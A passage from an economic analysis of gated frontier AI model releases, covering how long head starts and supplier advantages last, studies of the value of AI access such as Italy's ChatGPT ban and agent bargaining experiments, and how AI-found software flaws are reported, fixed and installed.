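If 5% of the clients leave each month, g is 0.95 and R is $800,000, nearly seven times what the contractor gained during the head start. Suppose also that working for these clients gives the contractor data that improves its product, so that every 100 clients attract 3 new ones a month. Then g is 0.98 and R is $2 million. If every 100 clients attract 6, g is 1.01 and the advantage grows by 1% a month until the contractor runs out of clients to win or a competitor overtakes it.

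With a patent, the advantage may not shrink at all until the patent expires. Better AI research can push g above 1 if each model helps to build the next one.

Cutting the head start from six weeks to three halves the contractor's gain from cheaper labour, but leaves most of R in place if the contractor signs most of the 20 clients in the first fortnight. A large R doesn't imply a large benefit to society, because the contractor took these clients from other firms.

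### Why abilities spread while leaders stay ahead

How fast an advantage fades depends partly on how soon others can get an equally good model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, study what happens as training gets cheaper. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Cheaper chips and better algorithms both contributed.

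Pilz and colleagues divide the consequences into two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of ability. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, gets a better model for the same money. Small developers reach abilities that only the leaders used to have, while the leaders move on to new ones.

Suppose the cost of reaching any given ability halves every year. One developer always spends $1 billion on a model and another always spends $125 million, an eighth as much. Costs have to halve three times before the smaller developer can afford what the larger one already has, so it stays three years behind. Both keep improving, but the lag shrinks only if the smaller developer spends more or finds better methods. If it doubles its budget, the lag falls to two years.

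The value of a head start depends on the task. Some tasks have a ceiling beyond which a better model adds nothing useful. Computers could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so stronger models had little left to improve. Followers catch up once the leaders reach a ceiling. Even then, Pilz and colleagues note, leaders may keep their customers by building AI into products that people already use. The ceiling matters less in zero-sum competition, where the value comes from beating an opponent. In algorithmic trading and lawsuits, for example, Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders may continue to dominate with only a slightly better model.

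Their analysis assumes that developers can use only the AI models they train themselves. That is a reasonable assumption about competing developers but not about their customers. A dental practice can rent the strongest public model the day it comes out, without waiting for training costs to fall. For customers, the gap depends mainly on when the developer chooses to release the model.

### Measuring the gap in months

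Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI ability, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 5-point gap equals about four months of progress.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a developer can keep an ability scarce. Epoch AI's latest overall estimate, from 29 May 2026, is that they have lagged closed models by four months on average since January. Epoch also puts the gap at 8 points on its index, which would take about seven months to gain at the average pace of 14 points a year. OpenAI took more than eight months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, Epoch's own example of a gap that size. Counting the months since a closed model first reached a score can give a different lag from dividing points by the average pace, because the index rises in jumps when new models come out.

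The two methods do agree for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). It scored 157.3, about 5 points below Fable 5, then the highest-scoring public model. At the average pace, that gap is a lag of 4.4 months. A closed model had first passed Kimi K3's score on 5 March, also 4.4 months before the announcement. The margins of error on the scores are several points wide, so the exact match is partly luck.

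The lag is somewhat longer in cybersecurity, the ability developers most often withhold. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate of six to seven months, dated 16 October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, and six to ten months for earlier ones.

Closed rivals catch up sooner. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, published by The Decoder, reports that the top place on the index changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and that a model typically held it for about seven weeks. Yet Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind. The London trading races were similar, in that six firms won most of the time but often lost to one another. A customer that depends on one developer may therefore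 lose its advantage in weeks, even though the leading group of developers stays ahead for years.

### Suppliers that compete with their customers

Besides deciding who gets access, a developer may compete with the firms it sells to. Anthropic, for instance, sells its models to makers of programming tools and also sells its own tool, Claude Code. Such a developer could weaken these competitors by giving them slower or less capable service, which economists call foreclosure. *The Inference Bottleneck*, by the economist Gaston Besanson, works out when this would be profitable.

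A developer deciding whether to give a customer worse service has to weigh the profit it would gain against the fees it could lose. Suppose a toolmaker pays the developer $10 million a year for access, and worse service would drive some of the toolmaker's users to the developer's own tool, bringing in $2 million of profit. The toolmaker might also close down or change suppliers. If worse service raises the chance of that by 10 percentage points, the developer loses $1 million in expected fees but still gains overall. At 30 points, it loses $3 million and would do better to maintain good service.

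In Besanson's model, discrimination pays when

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η / q.

The left side is the business the supplier wins. It grows with α, the share of a product's quality that comes from the AI model, and with m, the supplier's profit on its own product. S is the supplier's market share and s is the share of each rival. The right side is the fees the supplier loses. It grows with the access fee p, with the chance ρ that a rival is in the market, and with η, which measures how strongly that chance responds to q, the quality of service the rival gets. A supplier has the least reason to mistreat the rivals it serves when it charges high fees and they can easily leave.

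The direction of these effects is more reliable than the numbers Besanson attaches to them. The difference between the two sides should equal the gap in service quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Besanson reports a gap of 0.27 for Google. But with the stated inputs for Google (α = 0.8 and m = 0.4), the left side cannot exceed 0.16 at any market share, even before subtracting the lost fees. The figures can support at most a rough ranking of risks, which is how Besanson describes them, and should not be read as measurements.

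A supplier can also reserve a better model for itself and its partners instead of degrading a shared one. Besanson's extension describes this with the tier gap τ (here a fraction of the gated model's score) and exclusivity κ. The better model improves the partners' products and the supplier's own, so end users leave the excluded firms, and some switch to the supplier. The supplier's gain therefore rises with both τ and κ.

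The proof that more exclusion helps the supplier leaves out the fees that excluded customers would have paid for the better model. In the first part of the paper, those fees gave the supplier a reason not to exclude customers. Under the proof's assumptions, the supplier always gains by excluding one more customer, so it should never release its best model. Anthropic, however, opened the general abilities of Mythos to everyone after 63 days.

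### What the Mythos estimate leaves out

For Mythos Preview in April 2026, Besanson puts τ between 0.25 and 0.40 in cybersecurity and κ at 0.95, so their product is between 0.24 and 0.38. The value of κ doesn't match the paper's own counts of about 12 partners and more than 300,000 business customers, which give a κ of about 0.99996 (1 − 12/300,000).

The answer depends on who counts as a customer. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, reported over 1,000 Anthropic customers worth more than $1 million a year each. Sacra, which researches private companies, counts more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, and about 40 million smaller ones. The table assumes that every admitted organisation is among the customers counted, which may not be true.

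| Customers counted | Organisations admitted | κ | τ·κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 businesses | 12 | 0.99996 | 0.25–0.40 |
| 300,000 businesses | 50 | 0.9998 | 0.25–0.40 |
| 1,000 largest | 50 | 0.95 | 0.24–0.38 |
| 300,000 businesses | 200, after the June expansion | 0.9993 | 0.25–0.40 |
| 11,900 paying $100,000 or more | 200, after the June expansion | 0.98 | 0.25–0.39 |

The correction to κ hardly changes the product. Admitting 200 organisations instead of 12 makes no visible difference to it. Besanson suggests that regulators look more closely when the product exceeds 0.2. With τ at 0.25, Anthropic would have had to admit about 60,000 businesses to bring it down to 0.2.

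Counting customers also ignores how much each one spends. According to Sacra, Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If those five had access, the customers without it would account for at most about 75% of revenue, even though they make up almost 100% of customers.

The tier gap depends just as much on the choice of test. It was 1 on the hacking tasks that Anthropic's filters blocked in June, and less than 0.01 on the scientific research tasks in November.

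Even an exact value of τ·κ would not be enough to calculate the harm from exclusion. If 1% of the 300,000 excluded businesses compete with a partner in work where the missing ability matters, and each loses $1,000 a week for nine weeks, the total loss is $27 million. If 10% do and each loses $10,000 a week over the same period, the total is $2.7 billion, although τ·κ is the same. Besanson's estimate of the net effect of gating Mythos ranges from a gain to society of $5 billion a year to a loss of $5 billion a year.

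### How long the rent can last

Besanson claims that the profits from a gated model last until its release, but the claim rests on an economic model with only one supplier. Besanson leaves competition between several suppliers to later work. With rivals, the advantage ends when the supplier releases the model, another developer releases an equally good one, or an open-weight model catches up, whichever happens first.

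OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 and Fable 5, the public counterpart of the Mythos models, scored 162.5. That gap equals about three weeks of progress and is well within the margin of error. For general work, an excluded firm willing to change suppliers could therefore get a roughly comparable model after 16 days instead of 63.

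The same was partly true in cybersecurity. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. OpenAI also restricted the most sensitive uses of GPT-5.5, so its release did not give everyone this ability. But many more defenders could qualify for OpenAI's programme than for Anthropic's, and because the two companies compete for customers, they have less power over access than a single company would. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in this field, anyone could download a model with abilities like those of Mythos Preview by October or November 2026, whatever Anthropic decided.

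Besanson's claim is more accurate for customers who can't easily switch. A firm that has built its product around one developer's model may need months to move, although software that routes requests between several models makes switching easier. The claim would also have been more accurate in 2023. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release, while the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. A developer that got as far ahead as OpenAI did with GPT-4 could collect a rent for much longer.

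Besanson allows an exception for safety. If open access to a model would do serious damage and restricting access prevents enough of it, the restriction can benefit society even while the supplier profits. Suppose unrestricted release would cause $10 billion of expected damage, restricting access prevents 60% of it, and the loss of competition costs $2 billion. Society is then $4 billion better off with the restriction. Besanson judged in April that Project Glasswing qualified for this exception, partly because Anthropic had let direct competitors such as Google and Microsoft join.

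Substitutes weaken the safety case for restricting access, just as they reduce the rent. If another developer sells a similar model to everyone, attackers can use that one, and withholding the first model may prevent only 10% of the damage. In the example, the benefit of withholding it falls to $1 billion, less than the $2 billion cost. A developer can't consistently argue both that its restriction is harmless to competition because good substitutes exist and that it is essential to safety because they don't. It could resolve the contradiction by showing that the substitutes are good for ordinary business but poor for attacks.

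Dean Ball argued, in the passage that Willison reposted, that developers have only a few months to earn back much of a model's cost, so the fees lost by waiting give them a strong commercial reason to release it. Suppose a developer expects to earn $200 million a week until a rival overtakes it in 20 weeks. Holding the model back for the first nine weeks would cost it $1.8 billion of a possible $4 billion, minus whatever the early partners pay. The delay would be profitable only if the developer earned more than that from weakening its competitors.

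Ball was arguing against government restrictions on releases, but the reasoning applies equally to a developer's own decision to delay a release. It assumes that rivals, rather than the release date, determine when the profitable period ends, and the frequent changes at the top of the index suggest that they do. A developer short of chips loses less by waiting because it can use them to serve other paying customers in the meantime.

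### The developer's own head start

A developer's staff can use a model while the developer withholds it from customers. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview for 105 days before customers got Fable 5. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises about four points in that time. The developer pays only for computing, doesn't have to persuade anyone to give it access, and can get another head start with its next model.

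The most valuable use of a head start may be AI research. Suppose a private model speeds up a developer's research by 20%. In 15 weeks, the developer does 18 weeks' work and gains three weeks on its rivals. Once it releases the model, rivals can work just as fast, so the lead stops growing, but it doesn't disappear.

If the developer already has a better model in private use by then, it gains another three weeks, and after four such rounds it is 12 weeks ahead. The advantage compounds if the extra weeks also make each new model arrive sooner or help more than the last. But rivals also have private models and can learn from the ones their competitors release. Some may be early customers, as Google was for Mythos Preview.

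So far there is little sign of runaway leads. If private use had strongly compounded, one developer should have pulled away from the others, but different developers kept taking the top place on Epoch's index. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the index compares released models and so misses those that developers keep private. Tech Jacks Solutions, summarising Epoch's estimate of a four-month gap for open-weight models, likewise notes that the gap may be longer because the leading developers have stronger models they haven't published. The pattern could also change if models take over more of the research, since a private model would then speed up its developer's work more than it has so far.

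## Whether earlier or stronger AI gives its users an edge

The gain from a head start depends first on v, the value the early model adds each week. The closest measurements of v come from people who suddenly lost an AI tool, contests between stronger and weaker models, and workplaces that introduced AI gradually. Most of this research covers models from 2023 or earlier, and much of it compares having an AI tool with not having one, whereas a firm left out of a preview in 2026 could still use the best public model.

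### When Italy lost ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ruled that ChatGPT broke privacy law, and OpenAI cut off the service there until 28 April. OpenAI's strongest model, GPT-4, was 17 days old when the cutoff began. Few people expected the cutoff, and it had nothing to do with how useful ChatGPT was to business, so researchers could compare Italians with similar people elsewhere who kept access.

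Two studies of programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, reached different conclusions about beginners. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) examined the first four working days after the ban, while *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed programmers for 16 weeks.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
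|---|---|---|
| Users | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after it began | Eight weeks before, four during and four after |
| Measure of output | Whether a user produced anything that day | Number of contributions each week |
| Effect on all Italian users | None detected | Down 6.4% |
| Effect on the less experienced | Daily chance of producing something up about 2 percentage points, from 23% | Down 15.2% |

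Bonabi and colleagues suggest that the other study's four days were too few to show the full effect. That can't be the whole explanation, because they estimate a 7.9% fall in the first week alone, which includes those four days. The studies also differ in how they measure output, which countries they use for comparison, and whom they count as beginners (about half the users in the shorter study and the newest quarter in the longer one). These differences probably matter too.

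*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, reported that among about 8,000 professional users, Italian output fell by around 50% for two working days and then recovered. These results vary too much with the sample and the measure to give a precise value for v.

Kreitmeir and Raschky think beginners did better without ChatGPT because they couldn't spot its mistakes. They cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Their explanation was plausible in 2023 but is a weak guide to models that now write most of the leading developers' code.

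### Investors and analysts during the ban

The working paper *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared 228 Italian listed companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, shares of Italian companies in the industries most exposed to AI returned about 9% less than the comparison would predict. Small and young companies also did about 7% worse than large and old ones.

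The exposed companies' shares had not recovered two months after ChatGPT came back, so the 9% does not measure the value of a month's access. The paper suggests that investors had become less confident about how Italy would regulate AI, which would lower share prices even if losing ChatGPT had not hurt the companies.

The comparison of financial analysts is more convincing, because analysts in Italy lost ChatGPT while analysts abroad who covered the same Italian companies kept it. Across 177 analysts and 112 companies, those in Italy became 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast, relative to those abroad. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), also reports less accurate forecasts, and larger effects among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing. This is the Italian evidence closest to staggered access, because the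 analysts who lost the tool were competing directly with others who still had it.

The working paper also found that spreads on Italian shares widened during the ban, but less for companies with more foreign shareholders. This would be expected if losing the tool caused the widening, because investors abroad could still use it.

### Trading while ChatGPT was down

Technical failures are a cleaner test than a ban because they carry no news about regulation. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied American share trading during ChatGPT outages. Eight major outages occurred in trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting about two hours on average. Trading volume fell during outages, especially in companies that had just published news. Individual trades also moved prices less, which suggests that fewer came from well-informed investors.

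Two articles from Singapore Management University, where Cheng and co-authors did the research, differ on how much trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages. Vince Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* gives a fall of about 10%, while Alvin Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* gives about 6%. Chong's article also reports that the drop began around 30 minutes into an outage. Investors therefore seem to have used ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders, since otherwise volume would have fallen at once.

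Researchers disagree about who benefits most. Cheng and colleagues found larger effects where institutions that trade frequently owned more of the shares. He (2026), in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, found that trading by individual investors also fell, by 5.6%. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports that individuals' trading profits improved relative to institutions' as AI spread. These findings are compatible, because investors can rely heavily on a tool without earning much from it. A fall in volume shows that investors used ChatGPT but not whether they profited from it, since an investor who stops trading for two hours may miss a profit or avoid a loss.

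### Why losing a tool differs from getting one early

People who lose a tool lose the routines they built around it, and a new tool takes time to learn. Suppose a model saves a firm 10 hours of work a week but takes 15 hours to learn. A firm that already knows how to use the model loses 20 hours of savings if it goes without it for two weeks. A firm that gets the model two weeks early saves only 5 hours after subtracting the time spent learning, while one that gets it six weeks early saves 45. The early firm also keeps some advantage after general release, because its rivals still have to learn the model.

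The other difficulty is that the effect of a ban depends on what people can use instead. Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, and anyone could try to get round the ban with software that hides a user's location. But no equally good general chatbot was readily available. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 would make a better test of a frontier model's value, because customers lost it for 19 days while OpenAI's public models remained available. Researchers could compare firms that had built their work around Fable 5 with similar firms that used OpenAI's models.

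### When stronger and weaker agents bargain

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how the company let AI agents trade the belongings of 69 employees in December 2025. The employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents, each with $100 to spend, then negotiated without consulting them.

Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Because this assignment was random, differences in the employees' belongings or instructions are unlikely to explain the results.

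People using Opus completed about two more deals each than people using Haiku. For the same item, sellers using Opus got $2.68 more than sellers using Haiku, and buyers using Opus paid $2.45 less than buyers using Haiku. Opus was therefore worth about 12 or 13% of the average price of $20.05 to either side. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $38 using Haiku and $65 using Opus.

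If both sides upgrade from Haiku to Opus, these estimates imply a price change of only 23 cents. The price advantage comes almost entirely from having a better model than the other side, as in a trading race. Opus's extra deals may be a real gain, since a completed sale can leave both people better off.

The agents chose their own trading partners, so some of the price difference may also have come from Opus finding more eager buyers or sellers, which still helps the user but isn't the same as bargaining better.

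The people with Haiku did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant a fair deal, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. With so few people, that split could easily be chance, though some of them may have sensed a difference. Participants saw the results of all four runs before ranking them, whereas a buyer in an ordinary market sees only one result and has even less chance of noticing.

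Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found a similar advantage when they tested nine models in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent knew its budget. To estimate how much a weaker agent costs its user, they compared deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 with deals in which one side used GPT-3.5 or a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

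Sellers with a weaker agent received 9.5% less on average, and buyers with one paid up to about 2% more. The 9.5% applies to the sale price, so the percentage fall in profit is larger. If a dealer pays $24,000 for a car and would normally sell it for $30,000, a 9.5% lower price cuts the $6,000 profit by $2,850. The averages also give the most weight to expensive items such as property.

Weaker agents also broke their instructions more often. The smaller of the two Qwen models exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget and then paid more than the listed price. A user might notice these mistakes but not a slightly worse price.

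The gaps between models in both experiments were large. Haiku was Anthropic's smallest model, and GPT-3.5 was about two years older than DeepSeek-R1. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are much closer in general ability, so Mythos would probably give its users little advantage in ordinary bargaining. But a smaller gap can still matter. When Zhu and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen, the larger ones generally got better deals.

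### Narrower gaps inside a firm, wider gaps outside it

AI can reduce inequality among the people who have it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a company that gave its customer support staff an AI assistant in stages, so some workers had it before others. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on AI in software management, summarises their findings for 5,179 workers. Productivity rose, and newer and less skilled workers benefited most, while the most skilled gained little. The study first appeared in April 2023, so the assistant was much weaker than current models.

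In a more recent experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, AI again narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers, but its benefit was less clear. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that AI sped up customer service and raised customers' ratings, most of all for workers who had started with low ratings. But it did not reduce how often customers had to come back for more help, so ratings alone would overstate the tool's value.

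Suppose an experienced worker at each of two firms handles 20 calls a day and a new worker handles 10. One firm gets an AI model that raises these figures to 21 and 14. The gap between its experienced and new workers shrinks from 10 calls to 7. If each firm has equal numbers of both, the first firm's average rises from 15 calls to 17.5, while the other firm's stays at 15. New workers at the second firm are now four calls behind those at the first, but its experienced workers are only one behind. Being without the model would therefore hurt a firm with many new workers more than one staffed by experienced workers. The 15.2% fall among new programmers in Italy fits this pattern.

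Investment seems to work differently. In *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025), Sheng, Sun and colleagues found that hedge funds using generative AI outperformed other hedge funds by 2–4 percentage points a year, after accounting for ordinary market risks. Other types of investment company gained nothing. An earlier draft also found no significant gain for smaller, younger or less active hedge funds. Sheng and colleagues attribute the gains partly to staff with AI skills, which large funds can more easily afford.

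An AI assistant for customer support can suggest an answer that an experienced colleague already knows. An investor needs to find something that other investors have missed, and a tool that everyone has is less likely to provide it. This may be why AI helps the weakest workers most in customer support but the strongest firms most in investing.

The investment advantage also seems to shrink rather than compound. In *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, Chen, Sialm and Xu found that AI hedge funds did better than others in the early years, but their lead declined over time, even among early adopters. The research goes back to the early 2010s, so it includes much older kinds of AI. It also relies partly on how funds describe their strategies, according to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*, and a fund may mention AI to attract investors.

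### The firms that get in were often ahead already

Hedge funds choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may already have better staff. With a gated model, the developer also chooses who gets access, and launch partners such as Apple and JPMorgan Chase would probably have done well without Mythos Preview.

Suppose the firms admitted to a preview grow by 12% over the following year and the excluded firms by 5%. If both groups had also grown at those rates the year before, the model may have contributed nothing to the gap of 7 percentage points. A difference-in-differences comparison, like the one used for the Michigan survey, would remove this kind of steady gap.

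A firm that gets early access to a model may grow faster for reasons other than using it. The developer may admit firms that are already about to grow faster, or a firm may hire a team of AI engineers in the same month that it gets the model. Being chosen can also attract customers who take it as a sign that the firm is competent or secure, so the firm can gain even if its staff never use the model.

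The comparison of Glasswing firms with Chinese firms avoids part of this problem, because Anthropic's terms excluded the Chinese firms regardless of their ability. But it measured disclosures of software flaws, not profits or market share. Early testers' results are even less useful. The trading firm IMC's results cover how well Fable 5 worked, not whether IMC made more money than its competitors.

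None of the studies described here isolates the commercial effect of getting a frontier model a few weeks before competitors, or follows similar businesses on the free and paid versions of one AI service. Project Deal comes closest to the second, but it lasted a week and involved colleagues selling their belongings.

### How to test the effect of a preview

GitHub's free Copilot programme shows how such a study could work. GitHub ranked maintainers of open-source software and gave free access to those above a threshold. GitHub's *Inside the research* explains that people just above the threshold are almost identical to those just below it, so comparing the two groups comes close to a randomised trial. This method is called regression discontinuity.

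*GenAI and the nature of work* (2025), from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports on a study of more than 187,000 developers from July 2022 to July 2024. Those with free access to Copilot spent a larger share of their activity on coding. However, developers below the threshold for free access could still pay for Copilot, so the study measured the effect of free access rather than exclusive access. It also did not measure whether developers with free access got ahead of competitors.

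A developer of frontier models could score applications for a preview, admit every firm above a cut-off and let researchers compare firms just above and just below it. Researchers would need each firm's sales, prices and profits from before the preview until at least a year after general release, to distinguish savings that end with the head start from customers gained during it who stay. They should also count every admitted firm, including those that hardly use the model, because the keenest users may differ from the rest. The Alibaba study estimates the effects of access and use separately.

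Comparing the sales growth of admitted and rejected firms would require many more firms than a typical preview admits. If sales growth has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across firms, a study of 20 admitted and 20 rejected firms would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 18 points. With 500 firms in each group, it would have the same chance of detecting an effect of about 3.5 points. The GPT-5.6 preview had about twenty partners, which is too few to reliably detect anything but a very large advantage.

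A comparison around the cut-off also applies only to firms that nearly missed it, and a bank like JPMorgan would rarely be one of them. A lottery would avoid this. If a developer has 1,000 qualified applicants but enough chips to serve only half, it could draw 500 at random to start now and admit the others five weeks later. Comparing the two groups would show how much the five-week head start helped.

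Even a lottery can overstate the gains from early access if the firms compete. Suppose each early firm takes $1 million of business from one late firm. The early firms end up $2 million ahead on average, though each gained only $1 million and total business did not grow. To separate new business from business taken from rivals, researchers would also need to choose whole markets by lottery, giving some firms early access in the chosen cities or industries and no firms early access in the others.

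## Security head starts and the people left outside them

Project Glasswing was meant to protect widely used software, so the best measure of its head start is how many people it made safer, including those who never used the model, before attackers had similar tools.

Making a system safer takes four steps. First, the model finds a flaw. Someone then checks that the flaw is real and tells the maintainer, the person or company responsible for the code. The maintainer writes and publishes a fix, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. An organisation that hasn't installed the fix is as vulnerable as it was before anyone found the flaw.

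### Many flaws found, few fixed

Anthropic reported that by 22 May, Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs much of the web's delivery network, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

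Nobody outside these companies can count all their repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that a flaw Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixes in its own products never appears in Anthropic's public figures. Those figures cover open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes the figures on a dashboard, and Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, has a copy of the May counts of reports and fixes.

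| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 possible flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. The number of reports without a known fix nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

Some of those reports need no fix, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an independent check. Outside security firms examined 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2%, but that rate may not hold for the rest. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

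Poireault's article reports 217 fixes, a figure from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). That figure counts the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's higher figure, 629, counts every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied. The higher figure measures repairs better, but it still means that maintainers have fixed only about one in eight of the reported flaws. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which KIberblick thinks may explain its harsh tone.

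The main shortage is of people to fix flaws. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code were much faster. In three weeks, Claude Security customers fixed over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, but the comparison suggests that a weaker model used by the code's owner can do more good than a stronger one whose findings go to busy volunteers.

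One remedy is for the sender to do more of the checking. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

### How long defenders had

Attackers need a model they can use without a developer watching or refusing them. The first serious candidate was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would let selected security partners use the model for two weeks before anyone could download it. If Z.ai kept to that plan, the model became available to download 143 days after the Glasswing announcement.

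Writing for Anthropic on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to reach that level within 6 to 12 months, but one company had apparently done so in less than four.

Epoch AI's estimate of the cybersecurity lag suggests that defenders had longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases the estimate on GLM-5.3, which it places level with the best closed models of around January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such models, which is a reason to prefer Epoch's estimate. About 20 weeks is therefore a cautious figure for the defenders' head start over people using downloadable models, though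 some attackers may have had good private tools sooner.

Z.ai's two-week preview was as long as the average time to write a serious fix, so it left almost no time to check reports or install updates.

### A published fix isn't an installed fix

Anthropic's dashboard doesn't count installations, and the company warns there that a released fix may not be widely used. The credit-rating firm Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to the magazine that published Poireault's article.

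Suppose 1,000 organisations use a program with a serious flaw (the numbers are invented). The maintainer publishes a fix four weeks into a 20-week head start, and every 13 weeks half of the remaining organisations install it. When the head start ends and attackers get a similar model, 426 organisations are still exposed. Finding the flaw and publishing the fix three weeks sooner would reduce that to 363. Installing the fix twice as fast would help far more, reducing it to 182.

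A published fix can also endanger users who haven't installed it yet, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out the flaw. Anthropic's summary of a June 2026 study attributes a large share of real-world harm to flaws that are already public but fixed on only some devices. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) relays a warning from the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn public clues such as code changes into working attacks, so keeping the formal report secret protects users less than it used to.

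A fix may be public before users can easily install it. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) describes research on fixes that are in a project's main code but missing from a released version. Finding these gaps has gone from very hard to very easy.

Publishing the fix is still the better choice if attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway. Suppose that attackers in the example learn of the flaw from the fix, and that without it, all 1,000 organisations would be exposed if attackers found the flaw themselves. Publishing then leaves fewer organisations exposed on average at the end of the 20 weeks only if attackers had more than a 43% chance of finding the flaw without the fix. If users install updates twice as fast, the threshold drops to 18%.

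Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different people are increasingly finding the same flaws, and shortens the company's wait before publishing a serious flaw from 90 days to 30. The change applies to flaws reported from 1 January 2027, and Anthropic can allow more time for flaws in systems that are hard to update. Under the old deadline, some serious flaws were still unpublished more than 90 days after Anthropic reported them.

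The ledger also contains some evidence of rediscovery. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted two findings marked as duplicates in September, and by November there were more than 1,600. Some may be flaws that Claude reported twice, and the jump may reflect a clean-up of the records, so the counts don't give a reliable rate of rediscovery.

### Who is safer without having the model

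Firefox users could benefit from Mozilla's 271 repairs just by updating the browser. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices, that could have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. Repairs like these benefit people without access to the model, even in countries with no Glasswing partners, though device owners may have to wait for the manufacturer to pass the repair on.

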